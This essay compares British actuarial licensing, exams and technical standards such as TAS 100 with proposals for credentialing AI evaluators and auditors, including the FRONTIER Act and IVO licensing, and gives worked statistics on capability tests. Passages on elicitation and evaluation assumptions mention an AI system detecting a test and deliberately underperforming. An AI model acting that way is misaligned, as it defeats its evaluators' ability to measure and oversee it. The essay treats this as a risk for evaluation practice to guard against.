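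This history supports the body-of-knowledge objection less than it might seem to, because the examiners did agree on questions. They lacked candidates, mostly because few software engineers needed a licence. Many states exempt engineers who work for a manufacturer or similar company from licensing, and employers rarely asked for one. The episode also didn't settle whether the ACM was right about false assurance, since too few people took the exam for anyone to tell whether licensed engineers wrote safer software.

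A voluntary certificate for AI evaluators could easily fail in the same way, because experienced evaluators might not apply. One interviewee thought people already doing the work had no need of a certificate. Requiring accreditation in government procurement, as has been proposed, would help by giving them a reason to apply.

### What an exam could test now

Groves and colleagues answer the objection with modular "tracks", which would let people qualify separately in areas such as technical testing, risk management or legal evaluation. Privacy professionals already do something similar when they add a certificate in healthcare privacy to a general one. A track could change or close without affecting the others. Qualifications could also expire. Toxicologists on the UK register recertify every five years, though that interval would be too long for some kinds of AI testing.

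The weakness of tracks is that they are small. American software engineering could not sustain even one exam, so an endorsement in AI control might attract only a handful of candidates a year. Examiners need reasonable numbers to tell a hard question from a bad one. For small specialisms, it would probably make more sense to assess practical work. Examiners could plant a fault in a model and see whether the candidate found it. They would not need to agree on the best method, because they would already know what the fault was.

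The other reply is to test evaluators on knowledge that changes slowly. Statistics is the best candidate, because a statistical mistake made today will still be a mistake in ten years. Suppose one model answers 82 per cent of 200 test questions correctly and another answers 85 per cent of a different 200, drawn from the same pool. The standard error of the difference is √(0.82 × 0.18 ÷ 200 + 0.85 × 0.15 ÷ 200), or about 3.7 percentage points. The three-point gap is smaller than that, so the result gives no good reason to think the second model is better, and an evaluator who reports an improvement has made a mistake.

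Exam questions on test design and ethics also stay relevant as the field changes. A candidate should know that a score means little if the model saw the test questions during training, and that she must not run a test five times and report only the best result. BABL AI similarly builds its courses around general frameworks where possible because the details change so fast.

An exam on these basics would be worth having, and the field could probably agree on one within a year or two. It would screen out people who can't interpret their own results, but it would not show who is good at frontier evaluation, where an evaluator may have to elicit an ability that the model does not readily display, or notice that the model behaves differently when it is being tested. Evaluators learn these skills mostly by practice, and the methods are still changing.

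Brundage and colleagues want funders to track whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. They propose this for another purpose, but it would also show when a specialism is ready for an exam. The IFoA relies on this kind of agreement when two people mark every script. Examiners cannot fairly fail a candidate for misjudging whether a model is dangerous if experienced evaluators given the same logs cannot agree on the answer.

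### Competing certifiers

Actuarial students in the UK qualify mainly through one body, while many bodies certify AI auditors. Faveri and colleagues worry that these certifiers will compete by making their training quicker and cheaper until the certificates mean very little. Competition is unlikely to improve quality here as it normally does, because certifiers compete for candidates, who mostly want to pass. The clients who rely on the certificates have no say in how hard they are to earn.

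Some products on the market already look like this. OCEG's *Integrated Artificial Intelligence Professional (IAIP™)* has an open-book exam in which candidates may use Google but not AI. The pass mark is 70 per cent, and candidates can retake the exam up to six times a year at no extra cost. A candidate with a one-in-five chance of passing each time would have about a 74 per cent chance of passing within six attempts (1 − 0.8⁶), even if she learned nothing in between. CertiProf's *ISO/IEC 42001* advertises an internal auditor certificate based on a one-hour, 40-question exam. CertiProf sold places at a discount before the launch.

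These examples do not prove that standards are falling, since they might just be cheap products for people who want an introduction. ISACA evidently sees a market for something more selective, but even ISACA has widened its entry rules by adding more accountancy qualifications to the three it first accepted (*Six additional global credentials now included among prerequisites*). This may only be fair treatment of accountants outside the United States, but an outsider would find it hard to tell, so a gradual decline in standards could go unnoticed.

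Faveri and colleagues want governments to set minimum requirements for training and credentials. They also suggest that, at the least, a government could require AI assessments without specifying their contents. Such a requirement would do little about the problem and might make it worse by creating demand for certificates without checking their quality.

A more promising minimum requirement would be to accredit the certifiers. An international standard, ISO/IEC 17024, already covers bodies that certify people, including the conflict of interest that arises when the same organisation sells the training. The American accreditation board has approved four of IAPP's privacy certificates under this standard. The AIGP is not among them, although IAPP (2025) says that the AIGP follows the same policies and procedures. UKAS could accredit certifiers in Britain, and could use its seat on the consortium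 to argue for doing so. Accreditation would catch a badly run exam more reliably than an exam with the wrong questions. To judge the questions, the accreditor would need the skills framework that the consortium is still writing.

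## Technical standards for actuarial work and for AI evaluations

Technical standards govern how an actuary does each job after she has passed her exams. The main British one is Technical Actuarial Standard 100 (TAS 100). The FRC published the current version, 2.0, in March 2023, and it applies to work completed on or after 1 July of that year. TAS 100 sets out what an actuary should consider before she picks a figure, what to write down, and what to tell the people who rely on the figure. It does not require the chain ladder or any other method, and it does not specify whether 40 per cent is the right figure for her motor insurer.

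### Which work the standard covers

The FRC's *TAS 100* (2023) covers "technical actuarial work", which it defines by two alternative tests. Work counts if actuarial science is central to it and it involves judgement, or if the intended user could reasonably take it for technical actuarial work because of how the actuary communicates it. The motor reserve meets the first test. A page of simple averages might meet the second if she sent it to the board as an actuarial valuation.

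All IFoA members must comply when they do such work for the UK operations of an insurer, pension scheme or similar body, even if they live abroad. Other people need to comply only if a regulator or a contract requires it. When the results are material, the actuary must state that she has complied and give the user evidence of compliance on request. A matter is material if it could influence a significant or relevant decision by the user.

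The seven principles in TAS 100 are mandatory and use the word "must". The application statements use "should" and set out what the FRC expects. An actuary may depart from these expectations, but she has to justify any material departure and show how she still met the principle.

### The seven principles

*Risk identification* requires the actuary to consider every material risk or other factor that she could reasonably know about. She must also consider how these risks are connected and how they might change over the period her work covers. Slow courts and rising care costs are connected risks for the motor insurer, because a claim that takes longer to settle is exposed to more years of rising costs. She should describe each material risk to the board and explain how she dealt with it.

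The *Judgement* principle bears most directly on the 40 per cent. The actuary must have reasons for the figure and consider credible alternatives, including other methods and data. She should tell the board which alternatives she looked at, or why she looked at none, and how far the result depends on her choice. The board learns much more from a reserve of £9 million if it also knows that 36 per cent would make it £10.7 million. If a decision based on her judgement will stand for some time, she must say what circumstances would call for a review, such as a new backlog in the courts.

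Under the *data* principle, she must check that the claims records are sufficiently accurate, complete and appropriate, and identify any material bias in them. If she leaves out a year in which a motorway pile-up led to dozens of serious injury claims, she should record the omission and the reason for it, and tell the board. If the records are poor, she should try to improve them, perhaps by adding industry figures, and assess the effect of any remaining weakness.

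*Assumptions* must be appropriate. The actuary must also consider them as a set, since several slightly optimistic choices can add up to a very optimistic result. The FRC expects her to check whether any assumption contains an adjustment "to reflect a desired outcome". Suppose the finance director insists on 42 per cent, which would cut the reserve to about £8.3 million. She should tell the board who chose the figure. If she thinks it is inappropriate, she must consider whether it could have a material effect, and the FRC's web text says she should indicate the size of any such effect.

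*Models* must be fit for purpose, with sufficient controls and testing. The actuary must understand what a model is for and where it becomes unreliable. The chain ladder method assumes that new claims will follow the pattern of old ones, so slower courts make her model less reliable as well as posing a risk to the insurer. She should explain this limitation to the board and say why she used the method anyway.

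The actuary's *documentation* must record her judgements, data, assumptions and model checks in enough detail for a technically competent reviewer to understand and assess them. The board may never read it, but another actuary should be able to work out from it why she chose 40 per cent.

*Communications* must suit the user's skills and knowledge. The actuary must say whom the report is for, who commissioned it, what its purpose is and in what capacity she is acting. She should compare the results with those of any earlier exercise, define terms such as "best estimate", and explain how much caution she has built in. She must leave out immaterial details that would obscure important ones, unless a regulation requires them. If she realizes that the board has misunderstood her, she must correct the misunderstanding.

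### How much is enough

Applying these requirements in full to every short answer to a client would be absurd. The FRC's *Technical Actuarial Guidance* (2025) on proportionality therefore advises actuaries to match their effort to the nature, scale and complexity of the decision, and to the benefit the user can expect. The FRC describes its guidance as "persuasive not prescriptive".

In one of its examples, the same method matters for one purpose but not for another. After a takeover, 30 employees join a large pension scheme on special terms that the existing valuation methods do not fully reflect. Their pay is not far above average, so they make a negligible difference to the scheme's three-yearly valuation, and the actuary might reasonably not tell the trustees how she valued them. But the trustees may also use her method to decide how much one of these employees can transfer out of the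 scheme. That could noticeably affect the employee, so the actuary has to give the trustees enough information to make a proper decision.

Another pair of examples concerns a life insurer that covers very little sickness risk but pays many annuities, so its solvency depends heavily on how long its customers live. Its actuary reviews the sickness assumptions only every three years and gives the board only a general sentence saying that she has made some minor judgements. When she proposes to replace the industry's mortality table with one drawn from the firm's own customers, she writes a detailed paper, summarises it for the board and compares the new table with the old.

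The October 2025 revision added examples about pricing general insurance under tight time constraints. People had asked for them during a consultation on the FRC's insurance standard, according to the FRC (2025).

Proportionality can let an evasive actuary avoid an awkward point by calling it immaterial. The FRC suggests that actuaries consider whether other practitioners would take the same view. That check is reasonable in a profession whose members have passed the same exams, but it would be weaker among AI evaluators, who have no common training.

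### Models the actuary did not build

The principle on models is harder to apply when somebody else built the model or when nobody can readily explain how it works. The FRC revised its guidance on models in October 2024, partly because actuaries were using more AI and machine learning. The FRC (2024) said the new examples dealt with bias, understanding, governance and stability.

According to the FRC's *Technical Actuarial Guidance* (2024), an actuary who runs open-source code or another firm's model remains responsible for checking that it suits her work. If a colleague runs the model and gives her only the output, she has to check the output as data or as an assumption, but she is not responsible for the model.

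An actuary can understand a model by reading its code and parameters. If it is too complex for that, she can use other techniques to explain how it reached a particular result, though she may need to consider their limitations. If she still cannot understand the model because of the AI in it, she may be unable to comply with TAS 100, and the FRC suggests that she reconsider whether the model is fit for purpose. This is fairly demanding, since accurate predictions alone might not be enough to justify using a model.

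The guidance also illustrates how checks might grow with the risk. The owner of a very low-risk model can review it herself. For a very high-risk model, people as independent of its developers as possible run a full set of tests and report the results to senior management. The tests might include trying the model on data not used to train it, or reproducing its output with a different model. If a model updates itself as new data arrives, the actuary may also need to track whether it is becoming less accurate or more biased.

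### What the sector standards add

TAS 100 is a minimum for all technical actuarial work. The FRC also has standards for particular sectors, including TAS 200 for insurance, TAS 300 for pensions and TAS 400 for funeral plans. According to the profession's magazine, *The Actuary* (2017), these cover work that the FRC considers a high risk to the public interest. A pensions actuary whose work falls under TAS 300 must also comply with TAS 100 (FRC, *Technical Actuarial Standard 300*).

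The extra requirements are more concrete. Under TAS 310, another pensions standard, the actuary must disclose which member characteristics she took into account and which groups she expects to subsidise others as a result. General requirements stay in TAS 100, and the FRC shortened TAS 200 by removing provisions that version 2.0 of TAS 100 already covered.

### The argument over version 2.0

The FRC's 2022 consultation on a draft of version 2.0 drew strong objections. The Society of Pension Professionals thought the existing standard had succeeded because it was concise and relied on judgement, and complained that the draft was "rules and checklist based". It predicted longer reports full of standard warnings that nobody would read. It also said that clients with small questions might go to advisers outside the regulations, or do without advice.

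In its response to the *Technical Actuarial Standard 100 General Actuarial Standards Consultation*, the Association of Consulting Actuaries also feared that actuaries would treat the application statements as rules. It wanted the FRC to put proportionality back at the start of the main standard instead of leaving it to guidance. Deloitte argued that a simple statement of compliance was enough for some work. Hymans Robertson, an actuarial consultancy, worried that competitors could use the evidence of compliance to discredit a reasonable approach.

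The IFoA (2022) went further and wanted the FRC to withdraw TAS 100, leaving only standards for specific kinds of work. It called TAS 100 "misconceived" from the start, rather than accusing the FRC of abandoning principles. It argued that identifying risks was not inherently actuarial, and that its own ethical code already covered judgement and communication. It also objected that the definition of technical actuarial work was too broad for members to tell whether it covered their work. Some had resigned from the IFoA to be certain that the standard did not apply to them, which also took them outside the ethical code and the disciplinary scheme.

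The FRC had already made its case before these objections, in its consultation paper *Technical Actuarial Standard 100* (2022). It said that principles made the standards "future-proofed" but left them open to interpretation. Some actuaries used checklists to show compliance, while others kept no explicit evidence of it. The FRC therefore proposed to keep the principles and add the application statements, from which actuaries could depart for good reason. When it published the final version, the FRC (2023) said it wanted to narrow the range of interpretations.

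The final text of TAS 100 differed little from the draft. MacLeod (2023), in *The Revised TAS 100, and consequential withdrawal of IFoA Guidance*, told the IFoA's Regulatory Board that the FRC had not specifically acknowledged its response. The FRC did reply to the criticism that TAS 100 strayed into ethics, saying that ethical standards typically deal with behaviour such as integrity and impartiality.

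The FRC was right that version 2.0 still relies on principles, since an actuary has to decide what is "sufficient" or "appropriate". But a long list of things she should report encourages checklists, even if she may depart from it. The FRC seems to have partly conceded this since. The Society complained that the draft guidance made actuaries document every immaterial risk and justify why it was immaterial. Under the 2025 guidance, it is good practice to note such a risk and do nothing further.

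Practice still varies under Version 2.0. *Actuarial Monitoring Programme*, a summary of the FRC's pilot reviews by the accountancy firm SDA LLP, reports that actuaries justified their reliance on centrally developed models in different ways. In some pensions cases, it was unclear how they had shown that a model was fit for purpose.

The IFoA's complaint is actually encouraging for AI evaluation. If much of TAS 100 is not specifically actuarial, other experts can borrow it.

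### Two hundred attempts and no successes

Suppose an AI developer wants to know whether its system can break into a simulated company network. An evaluator runs 200 independent attempts, and all of them fail. She could truthfully report that the system "did not demonstrate the ability", but a busy executive might take this to mean that the system can't break in.

As in the earlier example of 300 refusals, the failures only put a limit on the success rate. If *p* is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, the chance that all 200 fail is (1 − *p*)²⁰⁰. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 per cent:

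(1 − *p*)²⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/200) ≈ 0.015

The success rate could therefore be as high as about 1.5 per cent. At that rate, the chance of at least one success in ten further attempts is 1 − (1 − 0.015)¹⁰, or about 14 per cent. In 100 further attempts it is about 78 per cent. To get the highest plausible chance of a success in ten attempts below 1 per cent, the evaluator would need nearly 3,000 failures in a row.

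The 14 per cent is a cautious limit, and the best estimate is lower. If the evaluator had started by treating every possible success rate as equally likely, she would now put the chance of a success in the next ten attempts at 10 ÷ 211, or about 5 per cent. Actuaries call this built-in caution "prudence", and under TAS 100 they should explain how much of it a figure contains. Without that explanation, an executive who sees 14 per cent in one report and 5 per cent in another might think the second system was safer.

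### What the evaluator would have to disclose

To follow TAS 100, the evaluator would start by naming the report's intended user and the decision it will inform. A developer deciding whether to give the system to twenty trusted customers needs a different report from a developer deciding whether to release it to millions, because millions of users can make far more than ten attempts.

She would then state her *assumptions*. The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. It also assumes that future attackers will be about as skilled and well equipped as she was, that the released system will be the one she tested, and that the system did not detect the test and underperform as a result. She may have good evidence for some of these assumptions and almost none for others, and the report should make clear which are which.

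In the *data* section, she would explain how she chose the tasks and decided whether an attempt had succeeded. She would also give both the number of attempts she started and the number she counted. If the test software crashed in 20 of the 200 attempts, those runs don't measure the system's ability, so she should remove them and report that she did.

TAS 100 has no provision on the *effort spent drawing out the ability*, which evaluators call elicitation, though its duty to consider credible alternative methods comes closest. The evaluator would describe the instructions and tools she gave the system, the time and computing power she allowed for each attempt, and whether the developer had switched off the system's refusals. She should also report what happened when she tried harder. Suppose that doubling the time allowed raised the share of attempts that got halfway into the network from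 5 to 15 per cent. She would still have no full successes, but because the system did better with more time, the 1.5 per cent would apply only to the time and computing power she used.

In the phrase *limits of the model*, "model" has its TAS 100 meaning of a simplified representation of some aspect of the world that the expert uses to reach a result. The evaluator's model is the simulated network and the formula above, and the AI system is what she is measuring. This makes the duty to understand the model much easier to meet, because she can understand her own test network even if nobody fully understands the AI system. But if she uses a second AI system to judge whether the attempts succeeded, that system is part of her model, and she needs to know how often it is wrong. She should also say how the simulation differs from a real network, which might have weak points she did not think to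 include or staff watching for intruders.

Finally, she would show the *effect of changing an assumption*. The table below starts with the simple result and changes one thing at a time.

| Case | Upper bound for one attempt | Chance of a success in ten more, at that bound |
|---|---|---|
| 200 independent failures, 95 per cent confidence | 1.5% | 14% |
| 20 attempts crashed and do not count | 1.7% | 15% |
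| The grader misses one success in five | 1.9% | 17% |
| 99 per cent confidence | 2.3% | 21% |
| Real attackers succeed twice as often as the evaluator | 3.0% | 26% |
| 20 tasks with ten attempts each, where the system either always or never solves a given task | 13.9% | 78%, if the ten are different tasks |

The last case makes by far the biggest difference. If the system fails every attempt at a task it can't solve, repeat attempts add nothing to the first, and the evaluator effectively has 20 results instead of 200. Real tasks probably fall somewhere between this extreme and full independence, but a reader who sees only "200 attempts" can't tell where.

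The assumptions can also be wrong together. If the grader misses one success in five and real attackers succeed twice as often, the chance of a success in ten attempts rises to about 32 per cent. Under TAS 100, actuaries should show the combined effect of their judgements when it is material.

A careful evaluator already has nearly all of this information and could set it out in two or three pages. The numbers about real attackers are the doubtful ones, because she has no equivalent of an insurer's claims history to take them from. Under TAS 100, an actuary who has too little information to set an assumption reliably should consider the range of possible outcomes. The evaluator could likewise report what would follow if attackers did twice as well as she did, even though she can't say whether they will.

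### AI evaluation reports and assurance levels

AI evaluators have no binding, profession-wide standard like TAS 100. AEF-1, a standard for evaluators, deals with their independence. Brundage and colleagues call standards for how developers should work with outside assessors "nascent". They report that most outside assessments rely on public information, which rarely shows the precise conditions of a test, whether its conclusions apply more widely, or whether anyone softened or withheld bad results. A reader therefore could not confidently reconstruct even the first row of the table.

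Brundage and colleagues want audit reports to have a standard structure that covers scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. They also want each finding to include its assumptions and the conditions under which it holds. If an important assumption failed, the finding would lapse automatically. This is stricter than TAS 100. Under that standard, the actuary must say what should prompt a review, but the advice stays in force until someone carries one out.

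They would let auditors give the full report to the board, executives and sometimes regulators, and publish a shorter or redacted version. TAS 100 is simpler because it focuses on the intended user, who can ask for the evidence. AI evaluators have a good reason to keep some details secret, since the instructions that got a system halfway into a network might help a real attacker. Withholding the sensitivity table would be harder to justify, because it shows how much the conclusion depends on each assumption without revealing how to attack anything.

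The four AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues propose describe how far readers can trust an audit:

- AAL-1, the level that the best audits now reach, is their recommended baseline for frontier AI. The auditor can speak mainly about a particular system.
- AAL-2 is their near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The auditor sees more confidential information, relies less on the company's word and looks at the company as a whole.
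- AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, the auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company.

These levels measure something different from the 1.5 per cent bound. Two auditors could run the same 200 attempts and calculate the same bound, but one might take the developer's word that the system tested was the one it would release, while the other checked. The second audit would deserve more trust, but a higher level would not make the 200 attempts any more informative. An audit could also reach a high level with a poor test. A report therefore needs both the assurance level and the TAS-style disclosures, and readers should not treat the level as a grade for the AI system's safety.

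### Whether companies would game the standard

People who have to meet a standard have a reason to do so with as little effort as possible. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditing could become a box-ticking exercise and want auditors to protect their criteria against gaming. The risk is greatest for a numerical target. Suppose a regulator allowed the release of any system that failed at a dangerous task 200 times in a row. If a skilled tester could get a system to succeed 2 per cent of the time, the system would have less than a 2 per cent chance of passing (0.98²⁰⁰). A tester who made little effort might get the same system to succeed only 0.2 per cent of the time, which would give it a 67 per cent chance of passing (0.998²⁰⁰). The developer would have a strong reason to hire the second tester.

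Disclosure requirements are harder to game in this way because they have no pass mark. The lazy tester would have to report how little she did. She could lie, but a false statement is easier to prove than a lack of effort, and in a profession with a disciplinary scheme it could bring a heavier penalty.

The Society of Pension Professionals predicted the more likely problem, which is long reports full of standard wording. An evaluator could technically comply by writing in every report that "results may not generalise to other settings", which tells the reader nothing useful. The rule against obscuring important information helps a little. A required sensitivity table would help more, because it is difficult to fill in without thinking about the particular test. However the standard is worded, somebody competent still has to read the reports.

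### Whether standards can keep up

The FRC reviews its technical standards at least once every five years. The second version of TAS 100 took effect in July 2023, almost two and a half years after the FRC asked for views on the first. Brundage and colleagues expect that some audit conclusions could become misleading within days or weeks. A standard that specified how to test AI systems would probably be out of date before it took effect.

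The usual reply is that principles can stay the same while methods change quickly, and TAS 100 is fairly good evidence for this. The FRC first published its guidance on models in June 2023 and replaced it in October 2024 to deal with AI, without changing the standard itself. It has also revised its proportionality guidance twice since March 2023, according to its *General Technical Actuarial Standards (TAS 100) and Technical Actuarial Guidance (TAG)*. Similarly, the disclosures in the network example do not depend on how this year's AI systems work, so even after today's tests are obsolete, an evaluator will still need to say how many attempts she made and how hard she tried.

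But the FRC's experience weakens this reply. The FRC found that principles alone led actuaries to do different things, so it added the application statements. More specific requirements, however, go out of date sooner. An AI standard would face the same choice between general principles and specific requirements, with less time to make it. Advice on elicitation would need updating more often than even the FRC's guidance, which goes around 15 months between versions.

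Someone must also decide what the principles mean in a new case. Evaluators have not yet settled how much testing is "sufficient". They could still comply with a duty to disclose their methods, and the table shows how much readers would gain from that. But a duty to test sufficiently would mean little until evaluators had a body that could publish worked examples within weeks of a new method appearing, and withdraw them just as quickly when they stopped being useful.

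## Work the law reserves for approved experts

When a credential is voluntary, clients can hire someone who doesn't have it. A company can ask an economist instead of an actuary what a new staff benefit will cost, and an AI developer that dislikes a certified evaluator's methods can hire an uncertified one.

The law requires an approved person's signature for some decisions. The client can still look for a more agreeable expert, but only among people who hold the same approval and could lose it. An actuary who thinks a plan is unsound can delay it by refusing to sign, whereas an ordinary adviser can only object.

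With reserved work, a decision has no legal effect unless an approved expert has signed it. In other cases, the client must obtain the expert's opinion but may disregard it. British actuaries do both kinds of work.

### What the law requires of pension and insurance actuaries

A defined benefit pension scheme promises its members a pension based on their pay and length of service. With a few exceptions, section 47 of the Pensions Act 1995 requires the trustees of such a scheme to appoint an individual as Scheme Actuary. She usually works for a consulting firm, but the firm can't hold the post. The trustees choose and can remove her, and the Pensions Regulator does not approve the appointment. The IFoA's practising certificate is therefore the main outside check on whether she is competent.

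At least every three years, the Scheme Actuary values the scheme and certifies that she has calculated its liabilities as the regulations require. She must also certify the schedule of contributions, which sets out what the employer will pay and when. She does not decide the contributions, which the trustees normally agree with the employer, but the trustees can't complete the process without her certificates.

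An insurer chooses its own Chief Actuary, subject to the PRA's approval, who usually leads the firm's "actuarial function". Most insurers must have this function under Solvency UK, the British version of the EU's insurance rules. It coordinates the calculation of the reserves and tells the board how reliable they are. It must also give an opinion on the firm's underwriting policy (which risks the insurer accepts and at what price) and on its reinsurance (the cover the insurer buys for itself).

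Suppose the motor insurer from the earlier examples wants to cut its prices for young drivers by 10 per cent. The Chief Actuary might advise the board that the new premiums would not cover the expected claims. The board could cut prices anyway, but it would have her warning in writing, and the PRA could ask to see it.

The Solvency UK rules require the people who carry out the actuarial function to know enough actuarial and financial mathematics for the firm's business, but do not specify a qualification. The IFoA requires a practising certificate, which it can demand only of its own members. The PRA's approval therefore matters more for a Chief Actuary than any regulator's view does for a Scheme Actuary.

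### How an actuary gets and keeps a practising certificate

A committee of the IFoA decides who receives a practising certificate. An applicant must show that she knows the law and technical work that go with the role, has recent experience of it, and has kept her training up to date. She must also declare anything that casts doubt on her fitness, such as a disciplinary finding. The committee can refuse her or attach conditions, and she can appeal.

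Certificates last for a year. To renew one, an actuary has to show that she is still competent in the role it covers, so a Fellow who has spent several years in general management might not qualify. If she is refused, she keeps her Fellowship and can still do work that needs no certificate. The IFoA can therefore stop someone from doing one risky job without ending her career, which probably makes it easier to refuse a certificate.

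The certificate can also change faster than the exams. A collective defined contribution (CDC) scheme pools its members' savings and aims for a certain level of pension without guaranteeing it. Regulations due to take effect on 31 July 2026 will let unconnected employers share such a scheme. On 2 June the IFoA (2026) updated the list of competences that a CDC Scheme Actuary needs, with immediate effect. The new version covers the legal and practical differences between types of CDC scheme and the fair treatment of different groups of members. It also puts more weight on judgement, accountability and independence. The IFoA could do this in one document because it kept the existing structure and only a small group of specialists needs the certificate.

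### The Virgin Media case

A court case about a 1999 rule change shows how much can depend on one signature. Until April 2016, an employer could "contract out" of part of the state pension if its own pension scheme provided benefits that met a legal minimum. The employer and its staff then paid lower National Insurance contributions.

From April 1997, the law restricted changes to the rules of these schemes, to guard against employers contracting out and then weakening the benefits. The trustees had to notify the scheme's actuary in writing of a proposed change. The actuary had to consider it and confirm in writing that the scheme would still meet the minimum standard.

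In March 1999, a pension scheme whose sponsoring employer is now Virgin Media changed how it increased the pensions of people who had left the company but not yet retired. Nobody could produce the actuary's confirmation that the law required. In June 2023, the High Court decided in *Virgin Media v NTL Pension Trustees* that a change made without this confirmation was void. It also decided that the requirement covered improvements as well as cuts, and pensions that members had yet to earn as well as those they had already earned. Virgin Media appealed only the decision about pensions yet to be earned, and lost in July 2024.

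An example with invented figures shows why the last point was worth an appeal. Suppose a member joined in 1997, left in 2005 with a pension of £5,000 a year, and retired in 2025. The old rules increased pensions by 5 per cent a year until retirement, and the 1999 change reduced the increase to 3 per cent.

| If the 1999 change was | Pension at retirement |
|---|---|
| Valid | £5,000 × 1.03²⁰ ≈ £9,030 |
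| Void only for the quarter of the pension earned before 1999 | £1,250 × 1.05²⁰ + £3,750 × 1.03²⁰ ≈ £10,090 |
| Void altogether | £5,000 × 1.05²⁰ ≈ £13,270 |

The employer would have to fund an extra £4,240 a year for life for every member like this one, even though the actuary might have had no objection to the change.

The decision alarmed other schemes, many of which had changed their rules several times between 1997 and 2016. A valid change remains valid if the letter is lost, but trustees who can't find it may be unable to prove that it was ever written, and the actuary may have retired or died.

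Sections 102 and 106 of the Pension Schemes Act 2026 allow trustees to obtain the confirmation late. They can ask the scheme's actuary to confirm that one could reasonably conclude the change would not have stopped the scheme from meeting the minimum standard. If the actuary confirms this, the law treats the change as if it had always been valid. Trustees can't use this route if they have already acted on the basis that the change was void, or if its validity was already before the courts when the government announced the remedy in June 2025.

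The actuary may now have to give an opinion on a scheme as it stood 25 years ago. In May 2026 the FRC (2026) issued its final guidance on this work. The guidance uses examples to show how much evidence might be proportionate when records are incomplete, but it does not prescribe a method. An actuary who finds too little evidence should still refuse to give the opinion, which leaves the trustees no better off after paying for an investigation.

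Members have good reason to want a rule this strict. They could not have judged in 1999 whether a change left their benefits above the minimum, and a fine might not have deterred an employer that stood to save millions. Making the change void removed any reason to skip the actuary. When Parliament stepped in, it still kept the requirement for ongoing schemes, but gave them more time to meet it.

However, the rule treated a missing document just like a harmful change. It offered no way to correct an honest mistake until Parliament passed an Act, nearly three years after the High Court's decision. Anyone drafting a similar rule for AI should probably allow for late signatures from the start, and should consider how long people must keep the paperwork.

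### Hiring an auditor under the White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September 2026, asks for outside auditors but leaves the choice of auditor entirely to the companies. Under its four layers of control, a developer should have internal controls, a team that checks them, an external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether they work, and an independent board committee that oversees the rest (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The Accord mentions that it may eventually make sense to turn these measures into law, but it creates no legal duties.

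The six signatories have until 31 December to hire the auditor. As Desai points out, the Accord does not define who is qualified or what counts as independent. A company could keep its promise by hiring a firm that helped design the controls, or by agreeing a scope so narrow that the auditor never looked at its main risks.

The deadlines make this worse. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the companies have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum standards for their controls in place. They must therefore hire auditors a month before they have to settle what the auditors should check. Stan adds that no date has been set for the auditors to finish, so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract, even if no audit had been done.

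### What the FRONTIER Act would reserve

The most detailed American proposal is the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026). It would require two kinds of audit, and only one would need a licensed auditor.

The first applies to "large" developers, defined as those that have trained a frontier model and, over three years, have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI. Each would have to hire an outside auditor once a year to check whether it had followed its own published safety framework. The auditor would need "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting technical experts in the safety of frontier models. Neither the auditor nor the developer could have a financial interest in the other. The lead auditor would sign the report, but no official would approve the auditor beforehand.

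The second applies to "very large" developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period. They would have to retain a licensed independent verification organisation (IVO) to judge whether the framework and safeguards were good enough. The IVO would report at least every six months. Its lead partner would sign to certify that the report was accurate, that the IVO was qualified and free of conflicts of interest, and that the assessment followed the regulations.

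A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would issue the licences. An applicant would submit a plan describing its methods, how it would keep them up to date, and the technical qualifications of its staff. The bill requires no particular qualification. Before granting a licence, the Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan was "adequate to ensure" an acceptable level of risk.

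The bill counts a model's risk as acceptable if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. It defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. An IVO would have to estimate the chance of such an event without anything like an insurer's claims records. That would be difficult, and an Under Secretary who took "ensure" literally might not be able to license anyone. In practice, officials would probably have to read the word loosely.

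An IVO would lose its licence if its plan was misleading, if it seriously departed from the plan, or if it stopped being independent or failed in its other duties under the bill. It would also lose its licence if new technology made its methods obsolete. The same would happen if a model it verified turned out not to be acceptably safe, unless the IVO had reported the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. These last two grounds are more unusual, and an IVO could lose its licence under them even if it had done careful work by the standards of the time.

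A licensed IVO would, in contrast, have very little legal liability. It would be immune from claims over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed, except where its wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. Congress may think that no one would apply for a licence otherwise. But the main penalty for poor work would be losing the licence, so accountability would depend heavily on the Under Secretary's willingness to revoke it. Fathom, which supports the bill, counts the power to revoke licences among the bill's main strengths.

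The IVO's report would carry less legal force than the actuary's letter in the Virgin Media case. A late or critical report would not make a model unlawful, although the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the model in an emergency. A developer without an IVO would face a penalty of up to $1 million a day. The maximum penalty would be more than a fifth of revenue for the smallest developer covered, which earns about $4.6 million a day, but it might be negligible for a much larger company.

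The bill would require both the developer and the IVO to keep each assessment report and its supporting material for at least five years. That is probably long enough for systems that change every few months, but it would not have helped in the Virgin Media case, where 24 years passed between the pension rule change and the judgment.

The bill has sponsors from both parties. LegiScan's tracking page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), shows that it was introduced on 23 July 2026 and referred to two House committees the same day. If it has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

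### State measures and the EU code

The Institute for Law and AI describes how far several American states have gone with the same idea. Connecticut has gone furthest, with a pilot that allows its consumer protection department to approve up to five IVOs. A certificate from one of them would strengthen a developer's position in court, though the developer could still be liable.

California's SB 813 would have gone further by shielding developers from tort liability, which covers claims for harm outside a contract, if they met the standards of a private body accredited by the state's attorney general. As first drafted, the bill required applicants for accreditation to submit a plan, much as the FRONTIER Act would, and let the attorney general revoke approval on similar grounds, including obsolete methods. The bill failed in the 2026 session. Virginia has only told a state commission to study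 IVOs, so it has no approved auditors or rules for choosing them.

According to the bill-tracking site BillTrack50, the FRONTIER Act would override state laws that place new auditing duties on AI developers. Connecticut's pilot might survive because it rewards developers for seeking certification and does not seem to require it.

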